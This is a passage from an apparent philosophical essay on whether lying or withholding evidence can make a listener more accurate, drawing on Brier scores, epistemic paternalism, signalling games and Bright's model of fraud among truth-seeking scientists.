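The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it is about the listener's average credence, and the Brier score also depends on how widely his possible credences are spread. Suppose Alice's credence is 0.99, Bob's is 0.90, and the evidence is right only six times in ten. Alice expects Bob's average credence to rise slightly, to 0.901, but his Brier penalty to rise too, from 0.0180 to 0.0188. If she thinks he is already nearly right, she may prefer that he not see weak evidence.

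Alice has a much stronger reason to interfere if she sees the evidence first and finds it unfavourable. Suppose she starts at 0.9 again and the evidence is right eight times in ten. The unfavourable result lowers her to 0.692. If she shows it to Bob, he will drop from 0.70 to 0.368, and the gap between them will widen from 0.2 to 0.32. Kartik and colleagues note that a single piece of evidence can widen a disagreement in this way, even though both people expect evidence to narrow it on average. If she hides the result, Bob stays at 0.70, almost exactly where she now thinks he should be. By her estimate, hiding it improves his accuracy by 0.105, six times as much as the inflated mark did. She has no similar reason to report the result as favourable, because that would raise him to 0.903, well above her own 0.692.

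A person can therefore sincerely favour open inquiry and still want to suppress an unfavourable result once it appears. This calculation assumes that Bob does not know there was anything to report. If he knew that she passed on only good news, he could treat her silence as bad news, and a model of their exchange would have to account for that.

Lying is also less attractive when the liar expects the listener to get better evidence. Kartik and colleagues show this for a sender who loses some payoff when he exaggerates his own quality. The more the receiver will learn from other sources, the more the sender expects that information to correct the false impression, and the less he gains by creating it. Their result depends on assumptions, including that the sender's payoff rises linearly with the receiver's opinion. Alice cares about accuracy instead, but her expected gain from the lie also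 falls, from 0.0175 to about 0.011, if she expects Bob to see the new evidence after he hears about her mark.

### Epistemic paternalism

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman began the modern debate about keeping evidence from people for their own epistemic good. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* traces a narrow definition of this practice to Goldman's paper. On that definition, someone who controls the evidence on a question withholds some of it from another person, without that person's consent, to make them more likely to reach the truth. Goldman's main example is the law court, where a judge may keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes because they would give that information too much weight.

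The calculation for jurors has an advantage over Alice's, which requires her to be right about the question on which she and Bob disagree. The judge only needs to know that jurors overreact to criminal records, which researchers can study across many trials, and does not need an opinion about whether this defendant is guilty. Suppose that a criminal record should raise a juror's credence in guilt from 0.50 to 0.55, but in practice raises it to 0.75. Hearing about the record leaves the juror's credence 0.20 too high, which adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, while not hearing about it leaves the credence 0.05 too low, which adds only 0.0025.

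But the trial is a poor model for lying. Breakey points out that jurors know the court restricts what they may hear, so the restriction need not give them a false picture of the evidence. Breakey contrasts this with "rational manipulation", in which a persuader argues for a thesis they sincerely believe but deliberately leaves out true evidence that might lead the listener away from it. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission and may take the argument to be full and frank. This is much closer to Alice's hiding the unfavourable result.

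Later writers extended the idea beyond withholding evidence. Jackson's preferred definition requires only that the interference be intentional and significant, so it covers deception, giving someone unwanted information, and even choosing the order in which they hear the evidence. Jackson doubts that many real cases have a purely epistemic motive. A judge wants jurors to have true beliefs mainly so that they convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and would care much less about their accuracy if false beliefs led to better verdicts. When the motive is practical, improving the listener's Brier score is not enough to show that the deceiver chose well.

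Bullock frames this point as a dilemma. If true beliefs matter because they are good for the person who has them, then false beliefs can sometimes be justified for the same reason. A government might exaggerate the dangers of drugs to keep people away from them, or a doctor might give a patient a sugar pill and call it medicine. Someone whose final aim is the listener's welfare has no special reason to stop deceiving when the deception makes the listener's beliefs less accurate. If true beliefs matter in themselves, Bullock thinks their value rarely outweighs a person's claim to decide about their own inquiry. In her example, someone secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in physics. The sleeper has every right to complain, even though they may learn a good deal of quantum mechanics.

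Jackson agrees that the secret lectures are wrong, but treats whether an interference promotes epistemic goods on balance as a separate question. Some philosophers deny that there are epistemic reasons for action. Even if they are right, a person who wants a listener to be more accurate can have an instrumental reason to play the lectures.

*Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Simpson 2022) questions more directly whether the interference works. Simpson accepts paternalism in narrow settings such as trials, where the question is fixed in advance. Elsewhere, people's interests shift as they learn. In his example, someone comes to a library to read about the Vietnam War, and a well-informed stranger hides an unreliable book about the war before she reaches the shelf. She may then become interested in war photography or French colonial architecture, for which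 the book might have been a good starting point. The stranger could have found this out by talking to her.

In the exam case, Simpson's point applies to the weights. Alice needs to know how much Bob cares about her mark compared with the religious question, both now and later. If he later wants to know how hard the exam was, the mark will matter to him for its own sake, and its weight may easily exceed one fifty-seventh of that of the religious question. Alice may not know that his interests have changed.

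### Teaching by simplification

Teachers routinely tell pupils things they know to be false because they expect these will help them learn. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska 2024) discusses the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets around the sun. Atoms are not like this, but teachers use the model before introducing harder ones. Terry Pratchett, Ian Stewart and Jack Cohen called this a "lie-to-children", a false statement that prepares a child to understand a more accurate explanation later. A contributor to *Telling Lies to Children*, a discussion among geoscience educators, objects to the name, arguing that approximations are attempts to understand, not to deceive.

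Gaszczyk and Krogulska ran three experiments on whether people regard such explanations as lies, using pairs of stories that differ in the speaker's intention. In one pair, John, a physics teacher at a summer camp, explains the Bohr model to primary school pupils. In the first version he does so because he thinks a more complicated model would confuse them, and in the second because he wants to deceive them about what atoms are really like. People were more inclined to call the explanation a lie when the speaker intended to deceive. If lying does not require an intention to deceive, John lies in both versions. His pupils also gain some understanding of the atom in both, so his motive does not affect how accurate their beliefs are after the lesson.

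Suppose a pupil starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of four propositions: that the atom has a nucleus, that electrons lie outside it, that they can have only certain energies, and that they travel in circles. Her penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If John then tells her all four and she fully believes him, she is right about the first three and wrong about the circles, so her penalty is still 1. If he also warns her that the circles are only a convenient picture, and she stays at 0.5 about them, her penalty falls to 0.25. A lesson with a higher proportion of true claims could improve her accuracy even without the warning, but the warning would improve it further unless it confused her.

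Lepoutre calls a falsehood transparent if the speaker makes its falsity plain, for instance by calling it "a gross simplification", or if everyone already knows that the speaker is simplifying. A falsehood may be transparent to one audience but not to another. Physicists know what to discount in the Bohr model, whereas children may not. Gaszczyk and Krogulska reject the defence that John silently means "according to the Bohr model", because his pupils have no way of knowing this and will assume that he believes what he says.

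A teacher who simplifies deceives students when they take the simplification for the full truth and the teacher intends or relies on this. One test of whether the teacher relies on it is whether the lesson would still work if the teacher admitted to simplifying. Bullock gives the example of teaching students that Newton's mechanics is a complete account of the laws of motion, to make quantum mechanics easier to learn later. The students can learn Newton's equations just as well if the teacher mentions that they fail for very small things, so the false claim of completeness adds little. *How to Justify Teaching False Science* argues that the conflict between teaching false science and teaching only what is true can be only partly resolved, by making the aim of instruction an understanding of how science works. Given that aim, telling students that a model is a simplification is part of the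 lesson.

Another of Bullock's examples would not work after such an admission. A tutor falsely tells students to expect a surprise exam at some point in their course, so that they will revise more often. Suppose that revision takes a student from a credence of 0.5 to a well-founded 0.8 on each fact in the course. The expected penalty per fact falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Over twelve facts, that is a reduction of 1.08 points, slightly more than the one-point penalty for a firm false belief about the exam. But the tutor could get the same revision by actually holding an exam. The lie spares the tutor some marking, but it makes the students no more accurate than a real exam would.

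### True beliefs on false grounds

A commenter on Pruss's case asked whether Bob gains anything, since he reaches his higher credence by an unreliable process. A veritist can still count the increase in accuracy as a gain. Someone who values knowledge has more reason to object, though perhaps not in this case, since Bob would hardly know that the religion was true at a credence of 0.70 either. A listener loses more if he was about to settle a question with good evidence but stops looking because a lie has convinced him.

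The objection matters more when the falsehood serves as the listener's evidence than when it only leads the listener to evidence. Alice's mark is supposed to be Bob's evidence for the religion, so his extra confidence is only as well founded as the mark. In the surprise exam case, the false announcement only gets the students to revise, and their beliefs about the subject rest on what they read. They can come to know the subject this way, and they will still know it after they find out that there was never going to be an exam.

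Bob's extra confidence is much less secure. Breakey argues that when a persuader hides evidence, the resulting belief is vulnerable if the evidence later comes to light, and the listener may then trust the persuader less on other matters too. Pruss avoids this by stipulating that Bob has no plausible way of finding out. Suppose instead that Bob might find out, and that he would then discount other things Alice has told him about their religion, lowering his confidence to 0.60. By Alice's estimate, discovery would lower his expected accuracy by 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, whereas the lie would raise it by 0.0175 if he never found out. Even if the mark itself has no weight, the lie stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds about one in four. If his confidence would fall to 0.50, the limit is about one in eight.

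Even if nobody finds out, hiding evidence does not correct the weakness that made hiding it seem necessary. A listener who has misjudged a certain kind of evidence will probably misjudge it again, and Breakey notes that the listener also loses the chance to make the mistake openly and learn from it. The speaker may then have to keep hiding such evidence. She also does not hear the listener's objections to it, which might have shown her that she was the one misjudging it.

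## Signalling games: what happens when the listener knows the speaker's strategy

Alice's best opportunity to deceive Bob was to hide an unfavourable result, which would work only if he didn't know she had a result to hide. If he knows that she has seen a result and that she reports only favourable ones, he will infer from her silence that the result was unfavourable. His credence will then fall from 0.70 to 0.368, just as if she had shown it to him. If he thinks there is only an even chance that she has seen a result, her silence will lower his credence to 0.61. A speaker's gain from hiding or distorting information therefore depends on what the listener expects her to do.

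In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis introduced a simple model of communication. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each player gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The signals acquire meaning only through the way the players use them. In Lewis's version the players agree about which act is best in each state. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains that rational players can then maintain a system of informative signals, and that the philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce one too.

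### A sender who only wants the receiver to be accurate

Suppose the sender knows whether it rained last night. The receiver starts with a credence of 0.5 that it did, then chooses a new one after hearing her report. Both want his Brier score on that proposition to be as low as possible. If she always reports the truth and he knows this, his score is 0. If her reports are false 20 per cent of the time, at random, and he knows that too, he raises his credence to 0.8 when she reports rain. His score is then 0.04 if the report is true and 0.64 if it is false, for an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If he took the same reports literally, he would be certain each time but wrong one time in five, for an average of 0.20. With no report, he would stay at 0.5 and score 0.25.

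| Share of reports that are false | Receiver who knows the share | Receiver who takes reports literally |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

If a receiver knows that a sender always lies, he can reverse everything she says and learn as much as he would from a sender who never lies. A sender's reports are useless to him only when half of them are false.

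The general reason comes from how a rational receiver updates. Let *p* be his starting credence and *q* his credence after hearing a message, which depends on the message. If he updates correctly, *q* must average out at *p*, and the penalty he expects after each message is *q*(1 − *q*). Averaged over all the messages he might hear, his expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − Var(*q*),

where Var(*q*) is the variance of *q*, a measure of how widely his possible credences are spread around *p*. A variance is never negative, so he never expects a message to make him less accurate. Honest reports take him to 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 0.25 and a penalty of 0. Reports that are false 20 per cent of the time take him to 0.2 or 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.09 and a penalty of 0.16.

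The receiver also cannot learn more from distorted reports than from honest ones. If he gets honest reports, he can produce the distorted ones himself by reversing one in five at random, so he already has all the information they contain. This holds for any strictly proper score.

A listener who knows the sender's strategy can still be misled by a particular report. If she falsely reports rain, his credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and his penalty for inaccuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.64. But a sender who wants him to be accurate would not send that report. As long as he moves towards whatever she says, he will be more accurate if she tells the truth, whether or not it rained.

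The argument supports full disclosure, which is not quite the same as literal truth. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) points out that when messages don't directly affect payoffs, players can swap their meanings without affecting what anyone learns. If everyone said "dry" for wet and "wet" for dry, every report would be a lie by its ordinary meaning, and the receiver would still score 0. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender says the same thing in every state and the receiver ignores her. Neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone, so two people who both want the receiver to be accurate could remain at 0.25 without any deception.

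### Relaxing the assumptions

The argument assumes that the receiver updates correctly, knows how the sender chooses her messages, and starts from a credence that the sender also accepts. Messages must be free to send and varied enough to express what the sender knows. The sender must also care only about this receiver's accuracy, whereas a scientist who publishes a result may care about what a whole field will learn.

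A receiver who believes whatever he hears gives the sender no reason to lie. Honesty becomes more important, because a false report now gives him a penalty of 1 instead of 0.64. A problem arises only if she is uncertain and cannot say so. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.9 and she can say only "rain", "dry" or nothing. She expects his penalty to be 0.25 if she says nothing and 0.10 if she says "rain", so she should claim more certainty than she has. Overstating helps only if her credence is above 0.75. Sobel describes a similar case and calls the statement a lie, though someone who is 90 per cent confident may well believe what she says. He adds that a richer language solves the problem. If she could say "90 per cent", she would expect his penalty to be 0.09.

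The sender may also have a reason to say less, but not to say anything false, when sending a message lowers her payoff. In another of Sobel's examples, she wants the receiver to be accurate, but sending one of her two messages lowers her payoff by 0.1. She can still inform him fully by sending that message in one state and the other message in the second state. If the other message is silence, he learns as much from silence as from speech. There is also an equilibrium in which she never sends the message that lowers her payoff, and he learns nothing.

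The case for a false statement is strongest when the listener misuses true ones. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.6, and her listener always subtracts 0.2 from the number he hears. If she says 0.6, he ends up at 0.4, and she expects him to get a Brier score of 0.28, where lower is better. If she says 0.8, he ends up at 0.6, the credence she thinks is right, and she expects him to score 0.24.

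A speaker can't always correct for the listener's discount by exaggerating. If he subtracts 0.2 from every report, a speaker with a credence of 0.9 would have to say 1.1, so the best she can do is say 1 and leave him at 0.8. Every speaker with a credence between 0.8 and 1 has to say 1 too, and the listener can't tell them apart. If half of an audience subtracts 0.2 and the other half takes numbers literally, no single report can give both groups the right credence. A speaker at 0.6 does best to say 0.7, which leaves everyone wrong by 0.1.

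### Lying, deception and damage

On Sobel's definitions, whether a statement is a lie depends only on what its words mean and what the sender believes. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another message the sender could have sent, and damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a decision that was better for him.

By these definitions, the speaker who says 0.8 lies without deceiving, because no other number would have brought the listener closer to what she believes. Sobel's examples are sellers who inflate their claims and referees who overpraise job candidates, where the audience expects the exaggeration and allows for it. Whether the speaker deceives the listener about her opinion depends on why he subtracts 0.2. If he expects people to exaggerate, he correctly infers that her credence is 0.6, and an honest report would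 have misled him. If he thinks she has poor judgement, he wrongly believes that her credence is 0.8, so she has deceived him about her opinion, as in Krauss's footnote, though not about the subject itself.

Deception doesn't always damage the receiver. Sobel proves that it does if the receiver acts sensibly on his beliefs and two conditions hold. First, another message could have moved his beliefs straight towards the truth, raising the probability of the true state and shrinking the probabilities of all the false ones in the same proportion. Second, that change would have been large enough to alter what he does. If the change is not in a straight line, more accurate beliefs can still lead to a worse act. The exception is a decision in which each state has one right act and every other act has zero payoff. In such decisions, a deceptive message never leaves the receiver better off than the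 more accurate alternative would have, apart from ties. If he believes everything he hears and every false message would meet the two conditions, every lie is damaging.

Sobel also shows that when both players have the same payoffs, no message in equilibrium is damaging. If another message would have served the receiver better, it would have served the sender better too, and she would have sent it. This result applies to a sender who only wants the receiver to be accurate.

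### Skyrms's definition of a deceptive signal

Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs with those another message would have produced. Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), compares them with what the receiver believed beforehand. On his account, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically, gains from doing so and leaves the receiver worse off. He measures the gain and the loss against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state.

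In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis (not the Lewis who invented signalling games) think this counts too much as deception. They discuss one of Skyrms's games, which they call Game 1, and imagine it as a mating game. Females come in three equally common types, and a male has to choose where to mate. In each cell of the table, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

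| Type of female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared signal assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two types that send it. He chooses the beach, which gives him a certain payoff of 8, over the land or the water, where his expected payoff is 5. If the female is amphibious, she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The signal has also raised the probability of a false state, that she is terrestrial, from 1/3 to 1/2, so she has deceived him on Skyrms's definition.

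Fallis and Lewis compare this with a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. A player lifts one cup and finds nothing. The probability for each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2, including the wrong one, but the player has plainly learned something. In the mating game, the male's Brier penalty, summed over the three types, falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Godfrey-Smith makes the same objection, pointing out that the signal correctly indicates that the female is terrestrial or amphibious, though she could have given more information.

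The same game also has an equilibrium in which females deceive. A terrestrial female says "terrestrial" seven times in nine and "amphibious" otherwise, and an amphibious female does the reverse. When an amphibious female says "terrestrial", the male assigns the truth a probability of only 2/9, and his penalty for inaccuracy rises from 0.67 to 1.21. He chooses the beach after either signal, so she gets her 10. If she had said "amphibious", his beliefs would have been more accurate, but he would have gone to the same beach. On Sobel's definitions her signal is both deceptive and damaging, because the aquatic females' signal would have led him to the water, where he would have got 10 instead of 8. Yet that signal would have made him wrongly certain that she was purely aquatic.

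Yet the male is more accurate on average in this equilibrium than in the one without deception, where terrestrial and amphibious females always send the same signal. His average penalty is 0.23, compared with 0.33 in the other. The signals "terrestrial" and "amphibious" mislead him two times in nine, but they also carry information that the shared signal lacks. A receiver who wants accuracy should therefore judge the sender's whole strategy, and may do better with one that sometimes deceives him than with one that is vague. Full honesty would be better than either, with a penalty of 0.

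Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In another of their games, a sender gets a payoff of 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so she benefits on Skyrms's measure. But she would get 12 from a signal that gave the receiver no information, so the misleading signal may be a mistake that she will learn to avoid.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time and treats the sender and receiver as jointly designing a channel that has to serve them both. In the mating game, females can average 10 while males average 8.67, or males can average 10 while females average 4.67. A compromise halfway between these gives females an average of 7.33 and males 9.33. To reach it, terrestrial females send the signal for the beach 70 per cent of the time and amphibious females 30 per cent. When an amphibious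 female sends it, the male's credence that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and his Brier penalty rises by 0.31. The signal therefore misleads him even by the stricter measure Fallis and Lewis prefer, although the arrangement is fair to both sides.

Martínez concludes that such signals need not be manipulative. This is a reasonable point about exploitation, but the male is still misled on those occasions. He accepts being misled because he wants good mating places more than accurate beliefs. The compromise is also not an equilibrium, so something would have to keep the players from deviating.

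### Kant and universal deception

Kant argued that lying would be self-defeating if everyone did it whenever it was to their advantage, because nobody would believe them. The blog post *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014) gives the example of an army that is ready to destroy a city to kill one general, but offers to spare the city if a prisoner reveals the general's location. If the army knew that prisoners always lied about this, it would destroy the city without asking.

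Skyrms claimed to refute Kant with a modified version of the mating game in which the players are in equilibrium even though every signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replies that Kant would not have called these signals deceptive, because they leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been but do not mislead her. Fallis accepts that Skyrms succeeds on Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's broader definition, which counts keeping someone from becoming better informed as deception.

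The formula for the receiver's expected penalty settles part of this dispute. If a receiver knows the sender's strategy and updates correctly, signals cannot make him less accurate on average, so informative signals must balance any misleading ones. But every signal can still be a lie. Suppose the general could be in any of a hundred places, and every prisoner names one of the 99 wrong ones at random. Each answer rules out one place, so it makes the army slightly more accurate, but the gain is too small to be useful.

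Godfrey-Smith builds something like Kant's idea into his definition of deception. He calls a use of a signal deceptive if making it more common would undermine the signalling system. False alarm calls fit this definition because animals would eventually stop responding to the alarm if false calls became more common. Fallis and Lewis reply that an amphibious female could say "terrestrial" every time and the male would still go to the beach. Martínez's *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* gives other examples in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. Whether frequent deception destroys trust therefore depends on whether the receiver has a better option than responding as before.

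Rare liars can deceive people very effectively even when everyone knows about them. A commenter on the post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* imagines a population that is 49 per cent good and truthful, 49 per cent evil and truthful, and 2 per cent evil liars. If a stranger answers "yes" to "are you good?", the listener's credence that the stranger is good should rise from 0.49 to 0.96. If the stranger is a liar, the listener's squared error then rises from 0.24 to 0.92. The listener has reasoned correctly, and asking greatly improves accuracy on average, but each liar succeeds because nearly everyone else who says "yes" is telling the truth.

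### Mimicry

Predatory fireflies of one species imitate the mating flash of another to lure its males and eat them. This is a standard example of deception in nature, but it is a problem for definitions of deception that depend on accuracy. The post gives figures for an invented version. A male approaching a new area has a credence of 1/3 that it contains a mate, 1/6 a predator and 1/2 nothing. At first only mates flash, so seeing a flash makes him certain that there is a mate. When the first predator imitates the flash, his Brier penalty over the three possibilities rises from 1.06 to 2.

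Now suppose that predators always flash and that the males have adapted. A flash rules out an empty area, so a male's credence becomes 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator sent the flash, his penalty falls from 1.06 to 0.89, so the flash has made him more accurate even though he may still fly to the predator and be killed.

Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that a predator's flash is no longer deceptive once the males have adapted, though they called the flash sneaky. They later proposed a new account of what signals mean, in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

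Another comment on the post shows that whether a lie makes the listener more accurate can depend on how accuracy is measured. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. She knows that two-thirds of witnesses want to help and a third want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Her credence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so she walks the wrong way. But her credence in north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because a hostile witness would name the opposite direction. She therefore becomes more accurate on a measure that uses only her credence in the true answer. Her Brier penalty rises from 0.75 to 0.89, because it also depends on how concentrated her credence is on a single wrong answer.

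### When the sender also has practical goals

If messages carry no penalty and the sender gains only when the receiver is wrong, talk is useless. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a game in which a sender sees a coin toss, reports the result, and is rewarded only if the receiver guesses wrongly. Any correlation between her reports and the coin would help him, so she has to make her reports uninformative, and he has to ignore them. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard, and lying is even harder* (2015) analyses a liar whose listeners believe him, but notes that they would eventually stop believing him if the game went on for ever.

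Most senders share some of the receiver's interests. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this case in 1982. Suppose a referee knows a job candidate's ability, *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and an employer forms an estimate, *y*. The employer wants the estimate to be accurate. The referee would like it to be higher than the truth by *b*, so her loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². This can be expanded as

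(*y* − *t*)² − 2*b*(*y* − *t*) + *b*².

The first term is the employer's inaccuracy, the second is a reward for raising his estimate, and the third is constant. The referee therefore cares about the employer's accuracy and also has a practical goal.

When *b* is 0.1, the referee cannot usefully have a separate message for each level of ability. She would always send the message for a candidate 0.1 better, and the employer would stop trusting it. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the employer estimates 0.15 after the first and 0.65 after the second. For a candidate at exactly 0.3, the referee wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. She prefers the first message for weaker candidates and the second for stronger ones. The number of useful messages grows as interests converge, reaching seven when *b* is 0.01. When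 *b* is 0.25 or more, the referee cannot tell the employer anything.

Everything the referee says in this equilibrium is true. The employer's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he heard nothing and 0 if she could tell him everything. She does not advance her practical goal on average, because he allows for her bias and his estimates are right on average. Her average loss is 0.041. It would be 0.01 if she could bind herself to full honesty, but she cannot make that promise credible. Sobel notes that both players would be better off in models of this kind if the sender could not lie.

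A true statement can also leave the employer with a less accurate estimate than a false one would. If the candidate's ability is 0.31 and the referee truthfully says "above 0.3", the employer estimates 0.65, which is off by 0.34. If the referee had falsely said "below 0.3", the employer would have estimated 0.15, which is off by only 0.16.

Crawford and Sobel assume rational players, but simpler learning processes give a similar result. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) varied how closely the sender's and receiver's interests agreed in a model of evolving signals. The level of agreement strongly predicted how much information passed, although in rare cases a good deal passed with almost no common interest.

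Bluffing in poker shows how deception can persist between rational opponents when signalling means risking money. Suppose a player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, the pot holds 1 unit, and she can bet 1 more. If she bet only with strong hands, her opponent would always fold. In equilibrium she bets with every strong hand and half of her weak ones, and her opponent calls half the time. The opponent knows exactly how often she bluffs but cannot tell which bets are bluffs. A bet raises the opponent's credence that she is strong from 0.5 to 0.67, so a bluff makes that credence less accurate. On average, though, her betting strategy makes the opponent more accurate, reducing the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.17, because a player who does not bet must be weak. Bluffing increases her winnings without improving anyone's accuracy. Sobel counts a bluff as deception, one that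 the player would have no reason to attempt if her opponent knew her cards.

### A model in which truth costs more

In *Mis-, Dis-, and Malinformation*, a working paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, Warin (2025) argues that even people who care about accuracy can rationally choose to spread misinformation. In his basic model, two content producers each choose between truthful and misleading messages. Truthful messages cost something to produce, for instance because they need fact-checking, while misleading ones cost almost nothing. Each producer's cost is either high or low, and neither knows the other's. A message reaches and persuades its audience with probability *p*. A successful message earns *B*ₜ if it is truthful and *B*ₘ if it is misleading, and Warin assumes that *B*ₘ is often at least as large as *B*ₜ in the short run.

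A truthful producer then expects *pB*ₜ − *c*, where *c* is the cost, and a misleading one expects *pB*ₘ. If *p* is 0.5, both rewards are 10 and the cost is 2, the truthful producer expects 3 and the misleading one expects 5. Under these assumptions, truthfulness can never be the better choice in the basic comparison, because it costs more and earns no more. It can be the better choice in the fuller model if a producer expects the other producer to be truthful too and this makes misleading messages less profitable. Warin also considers platforms that amplify misleading content, and this amplification makes truthfulness harder to sustain.

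Repeated interaction gives producers a reason to tell the truth, because audiences lose trust in those who mislead them. Suppose a producer earns 3 in every round by telling the truth, or 6 in the first round and 2 in each later one by spreading misinformation. Telling the truth is then the better policy if the producer values each round more than three-quarters as much as the one before.

The model explains why producers who want attention or money might mislead people, but it does not show that a concern for accuracy would lead them to do so, because none of its payoffs includes the accuracy of the audience's beliefs. Warin says that journalists with high ideals may choose accuracy even when it costs them more than they earn, which amounts to adding such a payoff. Suppose a producer also gains 2 whenever the audience comes to believe the truth and loses 2 whenever it comes to believe a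 falsehood. With the earlier figures, truth and misinformation then each have a payoff of 4, and any stronger concern for accuracy makes truth the better choice. The model also gives producers no option to stay silent, but a producer who cared only about the audience's accuracy and found the truth too expensive to publish would do better to publish nothing.

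## Models of scientific communities: when truth-seekers misreport their results

The argument for full disclosure in a signalling game assumes that the receiver knows how the sender chooses her messages and updates correctly on them. Scientists often don't do this. A busy reader may just count the papers that support each answer. *On Fraud* (Bright 2016) models a community that settles questions in roughly this way, and shows that caring about the truth can give scientists a reason to commit fraud that they would not have if they cared only about credit.

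Bright was responding to a popular proposal for reducing fraud. Many sociologists blame fraud on the competition for credit, and in 2012 the psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues suggested strengthening scientists' motive to get things right so that it could compete with their motive to get published. W. E. B. Du Bois had gone further in 1898, insisting that science has "but one simple aim: the discovery of truth".

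### The publication market

The model has a question and a list of possible answers, one of which is true. Each scholar receives a private signal, which represents the result of that scholar's own study. A signal raises the scholar's credence in the answer it favours, though not always above one half. Each scholar then publicly announces an answer, which need not match the signal, and the announcements count as votes that determine the consensus. Bright's theorems allow any voting rule under which an extra vote for an answer never hurts it, including majority rule.

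A credit-seeker gets a payoff of 1 if the answer she announced wins, and 0 otherwise. A truth-seeker gets 1 if the true answer wins, whether or not she announced it. A mixed scholar gets 1 only if the true answer wins and she announced it. In this model, a scholar commits fraud if she announces an answer other than the one her study favoured.

Bright's example has three scholars, two answers (K and J) and majority rule. Each cell below gives scholar 3's payoff for announcing K, followed by her payoff for announcing J.

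| True answer | What the other two announce | Credit-seeker | Mixed scholar | Truth-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Both K | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| K | One each | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| K | Both J | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| J | Both K | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| J | One each | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| J | Both J | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose scholar 3's study favoured J, but she still has a credence of 0.7 in K and expects the other two to split, so her announcement will decide the vote. If she is a truth-seeker, her expected payoff is 0.7 from announcing K and 0.3 from announcing J, so she misreports her result. A mixed scholar has the same expected payoffs, while a credit-seeker gets 1 whichever she announces.

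Now suppose fraud carries an expected penalty of 0.05, perhaps because there is a small chance of getting caught. The truth-seeker expects 0.65 from announcing K and 0.3 from announcing J, so she still misreports, and would do so for any penalty below 0.4. The credit-seeker expects 0.95 from K and 1 from J, so she reports honestly.

Scholar 3 can have good reasons to doubt her own study. If earlier work supported a credence of 0.78 in K, and studies like hers are right 60 per cent of the time, a result favouring J should lower her credence only to 0.70. Bright calls her false report a sort of noble lie. She leads readers to what she believes is the right answer by giving them a false belief about what her study found.

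### What a change of motive would do

Bright proves four theorems about these incentives. The Pessimistic Theorem compares credit-seekers with mixed scholars, and makes no special assumption about what scholars lose by committing fraud or how confident they are. It shows that a mixed scholar can have an incentive to misreport where a credit-seeker has none, as when K is true and the others split. It also shows that where only a credit-seeker has an incentive to misreport, the scholar must believe that her announcement won't affect the consensus. In the example, this happens when J is true and both of the others announce K. The credit-seeker gains by announcing K too, while the mixed scholar gets nothing whatever she says. Adding a concern for truth to a concern for credit can therefore prevent fraud only where the fraud would not have changed the consensus.

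The second theorem, which Bright calls Du Bois' Conjecture, partly vindicates the demand for a single aim. A truth-seeker has an incentive to misreport in strictly fewer situations than a mixed scholar. A truth-seeker whose study favoured J misreports only when K is true and the other two scholars split between J and K. A mixed scholar with the same result also misreports when K is true and both of the others announce K, because she wants to be on the winning side.

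The third theorem, Active Honesty, assumes that fraud slightly lowers a scholar's payoff. It applies when the scholar's announcement is decisive and she could make either the true answer or the one her study favoured win. A credit-seeker then always reports honestly, while a truth-seeker or mixed scholar may not. The result can reverse when the scholar is not decisive. Suppose scholar 3's study favours J, but she expects both of the others to announce K. A credit-seeker misreports, because she expects a payoff of 0.95 from announcing K and 0 from announcing J. A truth-seeker reports J, because K will win anyway and lying would only reduce her payoff by 0.05.

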